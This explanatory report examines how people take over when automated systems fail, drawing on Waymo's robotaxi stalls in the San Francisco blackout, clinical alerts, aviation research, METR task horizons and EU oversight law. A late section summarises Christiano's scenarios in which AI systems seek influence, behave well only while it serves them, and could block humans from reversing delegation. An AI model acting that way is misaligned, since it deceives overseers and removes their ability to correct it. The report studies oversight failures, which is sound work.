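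The timeline below combines two filings to California's public utilities regulator, one by Waymo (2026) and one by SFMTA. SFMTA wrote its filing, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), with the city's police, fire and emergency management departments.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | Waymo detects the first dark signals. Its cars have no notable trouble for several hours. |
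| 14:20 | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo that is blocking traffic. |
| About 15:00 | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power. Emergency dispatchers begin calling its hotline. |
| About 17:00 | Confirmation requests rise far above their usual number, and replies slow down. |
| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo on the way. It arrives 40 minutes late. |
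| 17:32 | Firefighters set out for another fire. A Waymo blocks one of their units, and at 17:53 a dispatcher is still on hold with the company. |
| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service. |
| 18:00–20:00 | The city receives more reports of problems with robotaxis than at any other time that day. |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the regulator's definition of a stop in which the car could not proceed without help. More than 96 per cent of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the car in the rest. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the county transportation authority's summary of a city hearing, both mistakenly report the stops as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis.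 Only 829 cars were in the area, so some must have stopped more than once.

Waymo also points out that the 1,593 stops include cars held up by ordinary congestion or other drivers. Without a manual review of each stop, nobody can be certain whether the car needed help.

### How a backlog grows

The power cut burdened remote staff by making many cars request help at the same time. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote assistance workers on duty at any moment for 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). About one worker for every 43 cars can be enough if the cars seldom need help and need it at different times.

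In an invented example, 20 workers can each answer two requests a minute from cars, or 40 in total. Hardly any car waits when 30 requests arrive each minute, but at 50 the queue grows by ten cars a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request will take seven and a half minutes to reach a worker. The workers still answer each request as quickly as before, so the delay can occur without anyone being startled, surprised or confused.

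The stopped cars made the problem worse by blocking other cars. Photographs showed some robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Stanford CIS, a centre at Stanford's law school, pointed out that staff might have to release particular cars first to clear the road. That is difficult if the system treats every request separately.

Each car notified Waymo that it needed help, but these requests did not warn the company that the whole fleet was in trouble. Waymo added an internal alert for a sudden rise in requests about dark traffic signals only afterwards. The company suspended its service about 55 minutes after the surge began, when city staff had already been calling for almost three hours.

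Suspending the service did not complete the takeover either. Clinicians at Michigan could ignore a model that was switched off, but Waymo still had hundreds of cars on the streets. The same software had to park them or drive them back to their depots during the blackout. This probably helps explain why reports to the city peaked after the suspension.

### What remote staff could and could not do

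Waymo's remote staff answer requests from the cars, and the driving software can use or reject their advice. They do not watch the cars continuously, so a worker may know nothing about a street until a request arrives. This is different from being out of the loop after watching automation for a long time.

Waymo's remote assistance staff cannot steer a car out of an ambulance's way. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports one exception: some workers in the United States can prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph to leave a traffic lane. Waymo said in February 2026 that this had never happened outside training. Tesla's remote staff, by contrast, can drive its cars at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report on seven companies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

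Remote advice can still determine what a car does. According to the same report, a federal investigation found that a Waymo had illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. The software could have rejected the advice but followed it.

If the remote staff cannot help, people at the scene have to deal with the car. San Francisco's firefighters first try hand signals and, if those fail, talk to the company through a microphone and speaker on the outside of the car. A company representative may then be able to reposition the car remotely or release it so that a firefighter can drive it away. During the blackout, Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency workers had moved its cars, but the city's records show at least four.

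The people who became the backup were already busy with the power cut. On 20 December the city's emergency dispatchers received about 40 per cent more calls than on an average day, and the fire department received 58 per cent more. Most of these calls had nothing to do with robotaxis. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times. They spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold, including 53 minutes on a single call.

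This took up about half of one dispatcher's time, averaged over the five hours. That is a modest share of a large operation's work, but the calls came when dispatchers were busiest, and some concerned emergency vehicles that could not get through.

### How much harm the robotaxis caused

The clearest harm is the 40-minute delay to the ambulance, though the city's filing doesn't report what happened to the patient. The city also recorded seven incidents in which Waymo cars blocked public transport, one of which delayed a vehicle by 41 minutes. It counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars in all between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday.

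The city acknowledges that it cannot fully separate the robotaxis' effects from those of the blackout. With the lights out, human drivers would have caused jams too, and the filings contain no comparable count of ordinary cars that blocked ambulances. But the city thinks its figures are too low, because staff put emergency work ahead of paperwork.

Waymo told the regulator that the event raised no safety or reliability issue that new rules should address, since its cars had handled the vast majority of dark signals. But cars that get through most junctions can still cause serious disruption. If one crossing in 100 had ended in a long wait, 7,000 crossings would have produced 70 stopped cars, any one of which could block an ambulance. The city argues that the risk grows with the fleet and that a major earthquake would be a much harder test than this blackout. It asked the regulator to require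 emergency plans and joint exercises.

Waymo wants fewer rules and the city wants more control, so the most reliable facts are those that one side admits against its own interest. According to SFCTA, Waymo acknowledged at the city hearing in March 2026 that the surge in requests had delayed its responses, including those on the hotline.

### Earlier and later incidents

Waymo's hotline had already failed the city once, six months earlier. On 8 June 2025, during another emergency operation, dispatchers called it five times and spent 38 minutes on the phone without getting an effective response. According to the city, Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor texted the company. The city's account does not describe what the cars had done.

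Waymo says its confirmation requests had worked well during smaller power cuts. That was little evidence of how they would work in a large one, because a system with almost no spare capacity works as well as one with plenty as long as staff can keep up with the requests.

Since the blackout, Waymo has added a way to mark a region as without power, which gives the cars more context so that they send fewer requests. This addresses the backlog, but it also means that staff check fewer of the crossings cars make in a blackout. The change is sensible if staff nearly always approved the crossings, but Waymo's filing includes no figures on how often they did.

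The company has also said it improved its staffing for major incidents, but it did not tell the city's supervisors how many people it had added. A state law required companies, from July 2026, to staff a line on which emergency workers can reach a person within 30 seconds.

Two later incidents suggest that fixing how robotaxis respond to blackouts does not fix how they respond to other disruptions. Traffic after the fireworks on 4 July 2026 stranded dozens of Waymo cars in San Francisco, and some ran out of power and had to be towed, according to *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026). When heavy rain flooded streets in the city on 18 November, several robotaxis could not get through and caused traffic jams, according to *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026).

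Waymo seems to have prepared better for the flood than for the blackout. It had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet before pausing the service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). A smaller fleet leaves fewer cars to rescue, but a company can prepare this way only for a crisis it sees coming. The news reports do not show how long remote staff or emergency workers took to deal with the stuck cars in either incident.

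### Limits of these records

None of these records measures startle or surprise, and nobody measured workload directly. The nurses' complaints and the long hotline waits are good evidence that people had too much to do. The number of alerts or calls shows how much work arrived, but not how much attention it took or which other tasks suffered. Piatek quotes Singh as acknowledging that the alert study did not quantify alert fatigue, the tendency to respond less to alerts when there are too many.

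The most useful figures on the takeovers in San Francisco are also missing. A stop had to last at least two minutes to be counted, but Waymo has not disclosed how much longer the stops lasted. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that in January 2026 the company refused to give even the number of stops, citing trade secrets. Waymo published the total three weeks later, but at the hearing in March it still declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic. All seven companies that Markey's office questioned refused to disclose how often remote staff help their cars. Without that figure, outsiders cannot work out how large a surge the staff could handle.

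These cases also cannot show how often AI fails in a crisis. A hospital whose alerts remained manageable in April 2020 had little reason to write to a medical journal, and a robotaxi that crosses a dark junction without help does not make the news. Even these records contain signs of such successes. The share of patients with alerts rose at most of the larger hospitals, but the changes were much more mixed at the smaller ones, and Waymo's cars drove through the first hours of the blackout without notable problems.

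## What the findings predict for people supervising AI systems

The sepsis alerts and the San Francisco blackout each involved one company's software and a limited group of overloaded people. In *What failure looks like* (paulfchristiano, 2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano had already described a much larger failure of this kind. He imagined a society that relies on automated systems to run companies, enforce the law and do much else. The systems sometimes fail blatantly, and people fix the small failures, which prevents medium-sized ones. But society grows more dependent on automation until it could not recover if many systems failed together.

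Christiano expected such a failure to come during a period of heightened vulnerability, such as a conflict between states, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. In his scenario, a few systems malfunction under the first shock and make it worse. This pushes other systems further from the conditions they were trained in, and they start to fail too. He also expected many people to fail, out of fear and because ordinary incentives had broken down.

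Part of this scenario depends on the motives of the AI systems, some of which have learned to seek influence and behave well only while that serves their aim. One objection is that the most influential systems would also have the most to lose in a catastrophe, so they would have reason to prevent one. Christiano's own median expectation was that people would align AI well enough to avoid catastrophe. But a crisis can disable machines and people together even if the machines have no motives, and this narrower claim is the one that research on people taking over from failed automation can help test.

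### Why average failure rates are misleading

The narrower claim is that the same crisis can cause both an AI system and its supervisor to fail. This assumes that a crisis gives supervisors more to do, that it makes AI failures more likely, and that people are worse at taking over when they are busy and surprised.

Suppose that crises fill 1 per cent of days. The AI fails on 0.1 per cent of calm days and 10 per cent of crisis days. When it fails, the supervisor's takeover fails 10 per cent of the time in calm and 50 per cent of the time in a crisis. (All these numbers are invented.)

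| | Calm days | Crisis days | All days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of days | 99,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| AI failures | 99 | 100 | 199 |
| Failed takeovers | 9.9 | 50 | 59.9 |
| Share of AI failures with a failed takeover | 10% | 50% | 30% |

An organisation that tested its supervisors on randomly chosen days would find that they failed about 10.4 per cent of takeovers, because nearly all of those days would be calm. If it applied that rate to the 199 AI failures, it would expect about 21 failed takeovers. The true number is 60, because half of the AI failures happen on the 1 per cent of days when supervisors do worst.

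The number of extra failures per day follows from a short formula, in which *p* is the share of days in crisis:

*extra joint failures = p × (1 − p) × rise in AI failure rate × rise in takeover failure rate*

Here the product is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.099 × 0.40, or about 39 in 100,000 days, which accounts for the gap between 21 and 60. This calculation multiplies the two increases, so there would be no extra failures if a crisis affected only the AI or only the supervisor.

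The result depends heavily on the guesses. If the AI failed on only 1 per cent of crisis days, which is still ten times the calm rate, takeovers would fail in 14 per cent of AI failures instead of 30 per cent. In the example, training would help most on crisis days. Halving the takeover failure rate on those days would prevent 25 of the 60 failed takeovers, while halving it on calm days would prevent about 5.

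### How well the premises hold up

Crises usually add work, but not equally for everyone. Dispatchers and nurses work in the middle of an emergency, while somebody who checks an AI system's bookkeeping in another city might have a normal day. Organisations can also prepare for a crisis they see coming, as Waymo did before the November storm. The premise is therefore most likely to hold for sudden crises and for people who work in them.

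The second premise has the weakest evidence. Neither the sepsis data nor the San Francisco records can be used to compare failure rates in calm and in crisis, so the hundredfold rise in the example is a guess. Newer AI models were trained on far more varied data than the old sepsis formula and may handle unfamiliar conditions better. But organisations also give them more varied work, and many use the same few models, so one fault can affect all of those organisations at once.

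A cyberattack is the clearest case for the second premise because the attacker may directly corrupt the AI's data while the security staff who would have to take over are busy with the attack.

The experiments with surprised pilots and with drivers in traffic support the third premise well for takeovers that last seconds. The effects of workload and surprise over hours are largely unknown, and trained teams like those in the nuclear power plant simulator may cope better than people working alone.

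The formula is sound, but nobody can yet put reliable numbers into it, so it is more useful for deciding what to measure than for forecasting a rate. The research on takeovers also supports three testable predictions about people who supervise AI.

### Fluent mistakes will cause late detection, not startle

An autopilot sounds an alarm when it disconnects, but an AI assistant that begins to give wrong answers usually keeps writing in the same fluent, confident style. Nothing startles its supervisor and, at first, nothing conflicts with their understanding of the situation. Similarly silent failures left some test drivers watching an obstacle until they hit it.

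A simple equation by Wen (2023), in *Alert of the Second Decision-maker*, helps to explain when surprise will fail to occur. Wen takes a quantity such as the pressure in a tank and subtracts what the human observes from what the AI observes. The true value cancels out, leaving only the errors:

*difference = (sensor faults + cyberattacks) − (human errors + sabotage)*

Wen argues that such differences usually confuse or surprise the operator. But the equation puts sensor faults and cyberattacks only on the AI's side, which is correct only if the operator has a separate view of the tank. Many supervisors of AI see only what the AI reports, so the same faults affect both sides and cancel out. The difference is then zero, and the supervisor is not surprised even though both the supervisor and the AI are wrong.

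Rosbach and colleagues (2025) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI's advice. The AI improved their performance overall, but in 7 per cent of cases bad advice led them to abandon a correct estimate. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, though it seemed to make them more severe, because the experts relied more on the bad advice. The result only weakly supports the view that pressure worsens takeovers. It suggests that hurried people may move further towards a wrong answer without accepting wrong answers more often.

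Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. Half of the doctors received advice containing deliberate mistakes on three of the cases. They scored 73 per cent on average, compared with 85 per cent for the doctors who received only correct advice. Knowing that AI makes mistakes evidently did not fully protect them. However, the experiment had no group working without AI, so some of the gap may be due to the loss of good advice. Everyone had the same time limit, so the experiment did not measure the effect of time pressure.

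Neither experiment reproduced a takeover in a crisis. The participants had no emergency to handle, and they had not had months of reliable service to make them complacent. An emergency and complacency would both probably make detection slower.

Researchers could test this prediction by having people work with a reliable assistant for weeks and then making it fail without warning, with an error message for some and fluent mistakes for others. They could measure how long each group took to doubt the assistant, and record heart rate and movement to detect startle. The prediction would be false if people noticed the fluent mistakes as quickly as the error message, or if the mistakes startled them just as much.

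### Partial failures will mislead more than complete ones

When a system is plainly off, its supervisor can simply conclude that it has stopped and someone else must do its work. Intermittent operation is harder to interpret because it supports several explanations at once. On Air France 447, for example, the stall warning stopped and restarted at misleading moments.

Software engineers have met the same problem. During an outage at Cloudflare, a company that carries a large share of the world's web traffic, the network sometimes received good configuration files and sometimes bad ones. The system kept recovering and failing again, and the engineers at first suspected an attack. Surfing Complexity's *Brief thoughts on the recent Cloudflare outage* explains that skilled responders often diagnose a fault by recognising the shape of a graph or recalling a similar recent failure. This usually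 works well, but it can mislead them when a new failure resembles an old one. The engineers might have found the bad file sooner if the network had stayed down, though one outage is not enough evidence to confirm that.

Partial failure is not always worse. After the Qantas 32 crew lost the autothrust, they benefited from still having the autopilot, because they could see which function had failed. The prediction therefore applies to systems that work intermittently or whose wrong output looks correct.

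A partly working AI system can save time if its supervisor knows it is faulty. In a hypothetical example, a system processes 100 requests for emergency aid and gets 20 wrong. Checking an answer takes three minutes, and handling a request by hand takes five. A supervisor who knows about the fault can check every answer and redo the wrong ones in 6 hours and 40 minutes. With the system off, handling all the requests by hand would take 8 hours and 20 minutes. If the supervisor doesn't know about the fault, the 20 wrong answers go out.

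Researchers could test the prediction by giving two groups the same workload and an assistant that goes offline for one group and gets a fifth of its answers wrong for the other. If the second group made no more errors than the first and found the right explanation just as fast, the prediction would be false.

### Extra time will help only people who can still do the work

The same crew could use their spare time well because they had the skills to do the work. A supervisor who has lost the skill, or never had it, may gain little from an extra hour.

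Research on airline pilots suggests that automation may weaken thinking skills more than manual ones. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and found that their instrument scanning and hand flying were mostly intact, even if they rarely practised them. The pilots had more trouble with mental tasks when flying without automation, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. This matters for people supervising AI because the work they hand to it is mostly mental.

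The most discussed evidence from medicine concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that began using such software at the end of 2021. They compared examinations done *without* AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 per cent of 648 afterwards, a difference of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

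Critics have questioned whether AI caused the drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. The study was also observational and compared different patients before and after.

Another reason for caution is that doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of the examinations done with AI, compared with 28.4 per cent earlier, without it. Since the software is supposed to help, something else may have changed between the two periods, such as the patients or the workload, or the doctors' own searching may have worsened by more than the software made up for.

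Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that took 2,000 examinations to build. The doctors may have kept the skill but got used to waiting for the software to mark a spot. If so, they might recover the habit of looking within days, whereas a lost skill would need retraining. The doctors in the study knew they had no AI that day, so the results cannot show how they would react if the software stopped working without an alert.

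An experiment to test this prediction would need to vary both time and practice. Some people could do a task themselves every week, while others go a year without doing it. Each person would then have either 20 minutes or four hours to take over the task from a failed AI system. If the prediction is right, the extra time would help the practised group much more. If the unpractised group used the four hours to catch up, the prediction would be false, and generous deadlines would be a good substitute for regular practice.

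### How much work a supervisor might inherit

How much work a supervisor has to take over depends on how much the AI was doing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how much a model can do by its *time horizon*, the length of task it completes half of the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 it was about an hour.

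A model that fails at such a task could leave its supervisor with more than three working days of skilled work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so the supervisor may also have planned for the work to take much less time.

If a task would take a person 27 hours and is due in eight, an agent working four times as fast would finish in just under seven, so the plan looks safe. But if the supervisor discovers after five hours that the agent has gone wrong, only three hours remain. Even if half of the work is usable and the supervisor knows which half, more than 13 hours of human work are left. Five colleagues could finish in time only if they divided the work almost perfectly, and METR deliberately chooses tasks that do not split easily into independent pieces.

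METR warns that its figures overstate how long an experienced insider would need, because the people it times start each task with little background, like new employees. This is a flaw in an ordinary estimate of productivity, but it may be quite realistic for a takeover, since a supervisor who has been watching results instead of doing the work is out of the loop and may know little more than a new employee.

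The figure of 27 hours is rough. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time barely changed under different assumptions. The horizons were less stable. A systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put the newest figure anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours.

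Real work is also messier than METR's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as those the companies saw in their own work. If Naam is right, companies that delegate very long tasks will often see failures. These would be harmful, but their frequency would at least keep supervisors alert and in practice. Takeovers may be most dangerous later, when failures on long tasks have become rare.

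Work that requires judgement raises a different difficulty. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations in its tests useful, although newer models came closer to the required standard. METR had experts on hand to judge those designs, but when no automatic check exists and the experts are busy with a crisis, poor judgement may go unnoticed for a long time.

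### How AI supervision differs from flying

Many AI failures leave hours or days to respond. A supervisor who finds a mistake in a report due next week can take a day to think, ask colleagues or start again. Some systems can stop, as the sepsis alerts did at Michigan, whereas a pilot has to keep flying. For such work, failure rates from stall recoveries and motorway takeovers probably greatly overstate how often supervisors will fail.

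An AI system may also be able to hand over its work better than an autopilot can. Surfing Complexity's *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* discusses a proposal to make AI agents the first to respond when software breaks. The agents would investigate, fix what they could and call a person only for a novel problem, handing over the evidence they had gathered. A good summary could save the person much of the time that reframing takes. But the proposal closely matches Bainbridge's warning, because engineers would lose the routine incidents they now practise on and keep only the hardest ones. An agent that has misunderstood the problem will also gather evidence based on the wrong frame.

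A second AI system could check the first or take over from it, and it would not be tired or frightened. This helps only to the extent that the two systems do not fail together, which Dung and Mai (2025) argue is true of any layered approach to keeping AI safe.

METR's data on GPT-5, a 2025 model, show that a copy of the same model falls well short of an independent backup. On tasks near its time horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, it would fail half of all first attempts, and two-thirds of those failures would be on tasks it never completes. A second attempt would therefore succeed after only one in six failures, compared with one in two if the attempts were independent. A different company's model might be a better backup, unless it had learned from much the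 same data.

Extra automation can also make a human takeover harder. Woods (2025) presents findings from aviation that one automated system can hide another's faults, or compensate for them until the aircraft is in an unusual state from which the crew find it even harder to recover. Similarly, a second AI system that quietly corrected the first might hide its faults until a hospital's records or a company's accounts were in a state that people found harder to put right.

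The most serious difference from aviation is that there may be no manual mode. A pilot whose autopilot fails can still fly the plane by hand. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano compared a future society to an employer that has delegated its work to 100 billion AI workers. People would then have no other way to get the work done, and the combined system would be powerful enough to stop them from reversing the change.

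Christiano notes in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* that people who deploy AI systems today often have to understand the field the system will work in, but that AI may take over this task too. This would be a practical problem even if AI never resisted people. Suppose that 200 people once scheduled a region's freight by hand, and an AI system now schedules ten times as much freight with six supervisors. If the system fails, six people cannot do the work of 2,000, however calm, skilled or well trained they are. They could still decide which deliveries matter most and cancel the rest, but that is quite a different job from taking over the schedule, and they would have to prepare for it before the failure.

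### What European law expects of human overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education, migration and access to essential services. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret and overrule their output, and stop them in a safe state. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations.

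The high-risk rules do not apply yet. Legislators postponed them in July 2026, partly because the technical standards that companies need to comply were late, as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains. The rules now take effect on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

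Article 14 addresses the right problems, but it relies on awareness more than the evidence justifies. Knowing about a system's limits did not fully protect the drivers on the test track or the doctors in Pakistan. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* reports a similar warning that too many people treat human oversight as a cure-all.

The requirement that a system be able to stop in a safe state has better support, because it reduces what the overseer has to work out. A person can stop a hiring system without knowing what went wrong with it. But when other people depend on the output, stopping the system is only part of taking over. A system that decides who receives emergency benefits may stop safely and still leave thousands of applications with nobody to process them.

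The article also doesn't cover how long an overseer has to act, how many systems one person may oversee, or how well they must perform while busy with something else. It does require oversight to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. A regulator could reasonably read "context of use" to include emergencies, but a provider could also meet the requirement as worded with tests in calm conditions, a weakness much like that of Boeing's simulator tests of MCAS.

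For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Governments can waive this in policing, border control, migration and asylum if the law considers it disproportionate. Two checkers are a real improvement if their errors are independent. If each misses one false match in ten, both will miss only one in a hundred. If an attack on a city leaves both so rushed that they miss half, they will jointly miss one in four, and more if they make the same mistakes because they are looking at the same poor image. (These rates are invented.)

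Training is another weak point. A separate article of the Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. But the 2026 amendment weakened the general duty to train staff, so companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough, only to take measures to support that understanding. The change may spare small firms some paperwork, and general lessons about AI would probably do little to improve takeovers. Overseers would gain more from regularly doing the work themselves and practising how to handle failures at busy times. The delayed standards could still specify such exercises, with measurements of how long overseers take to detect the fault and bring the work back under control.
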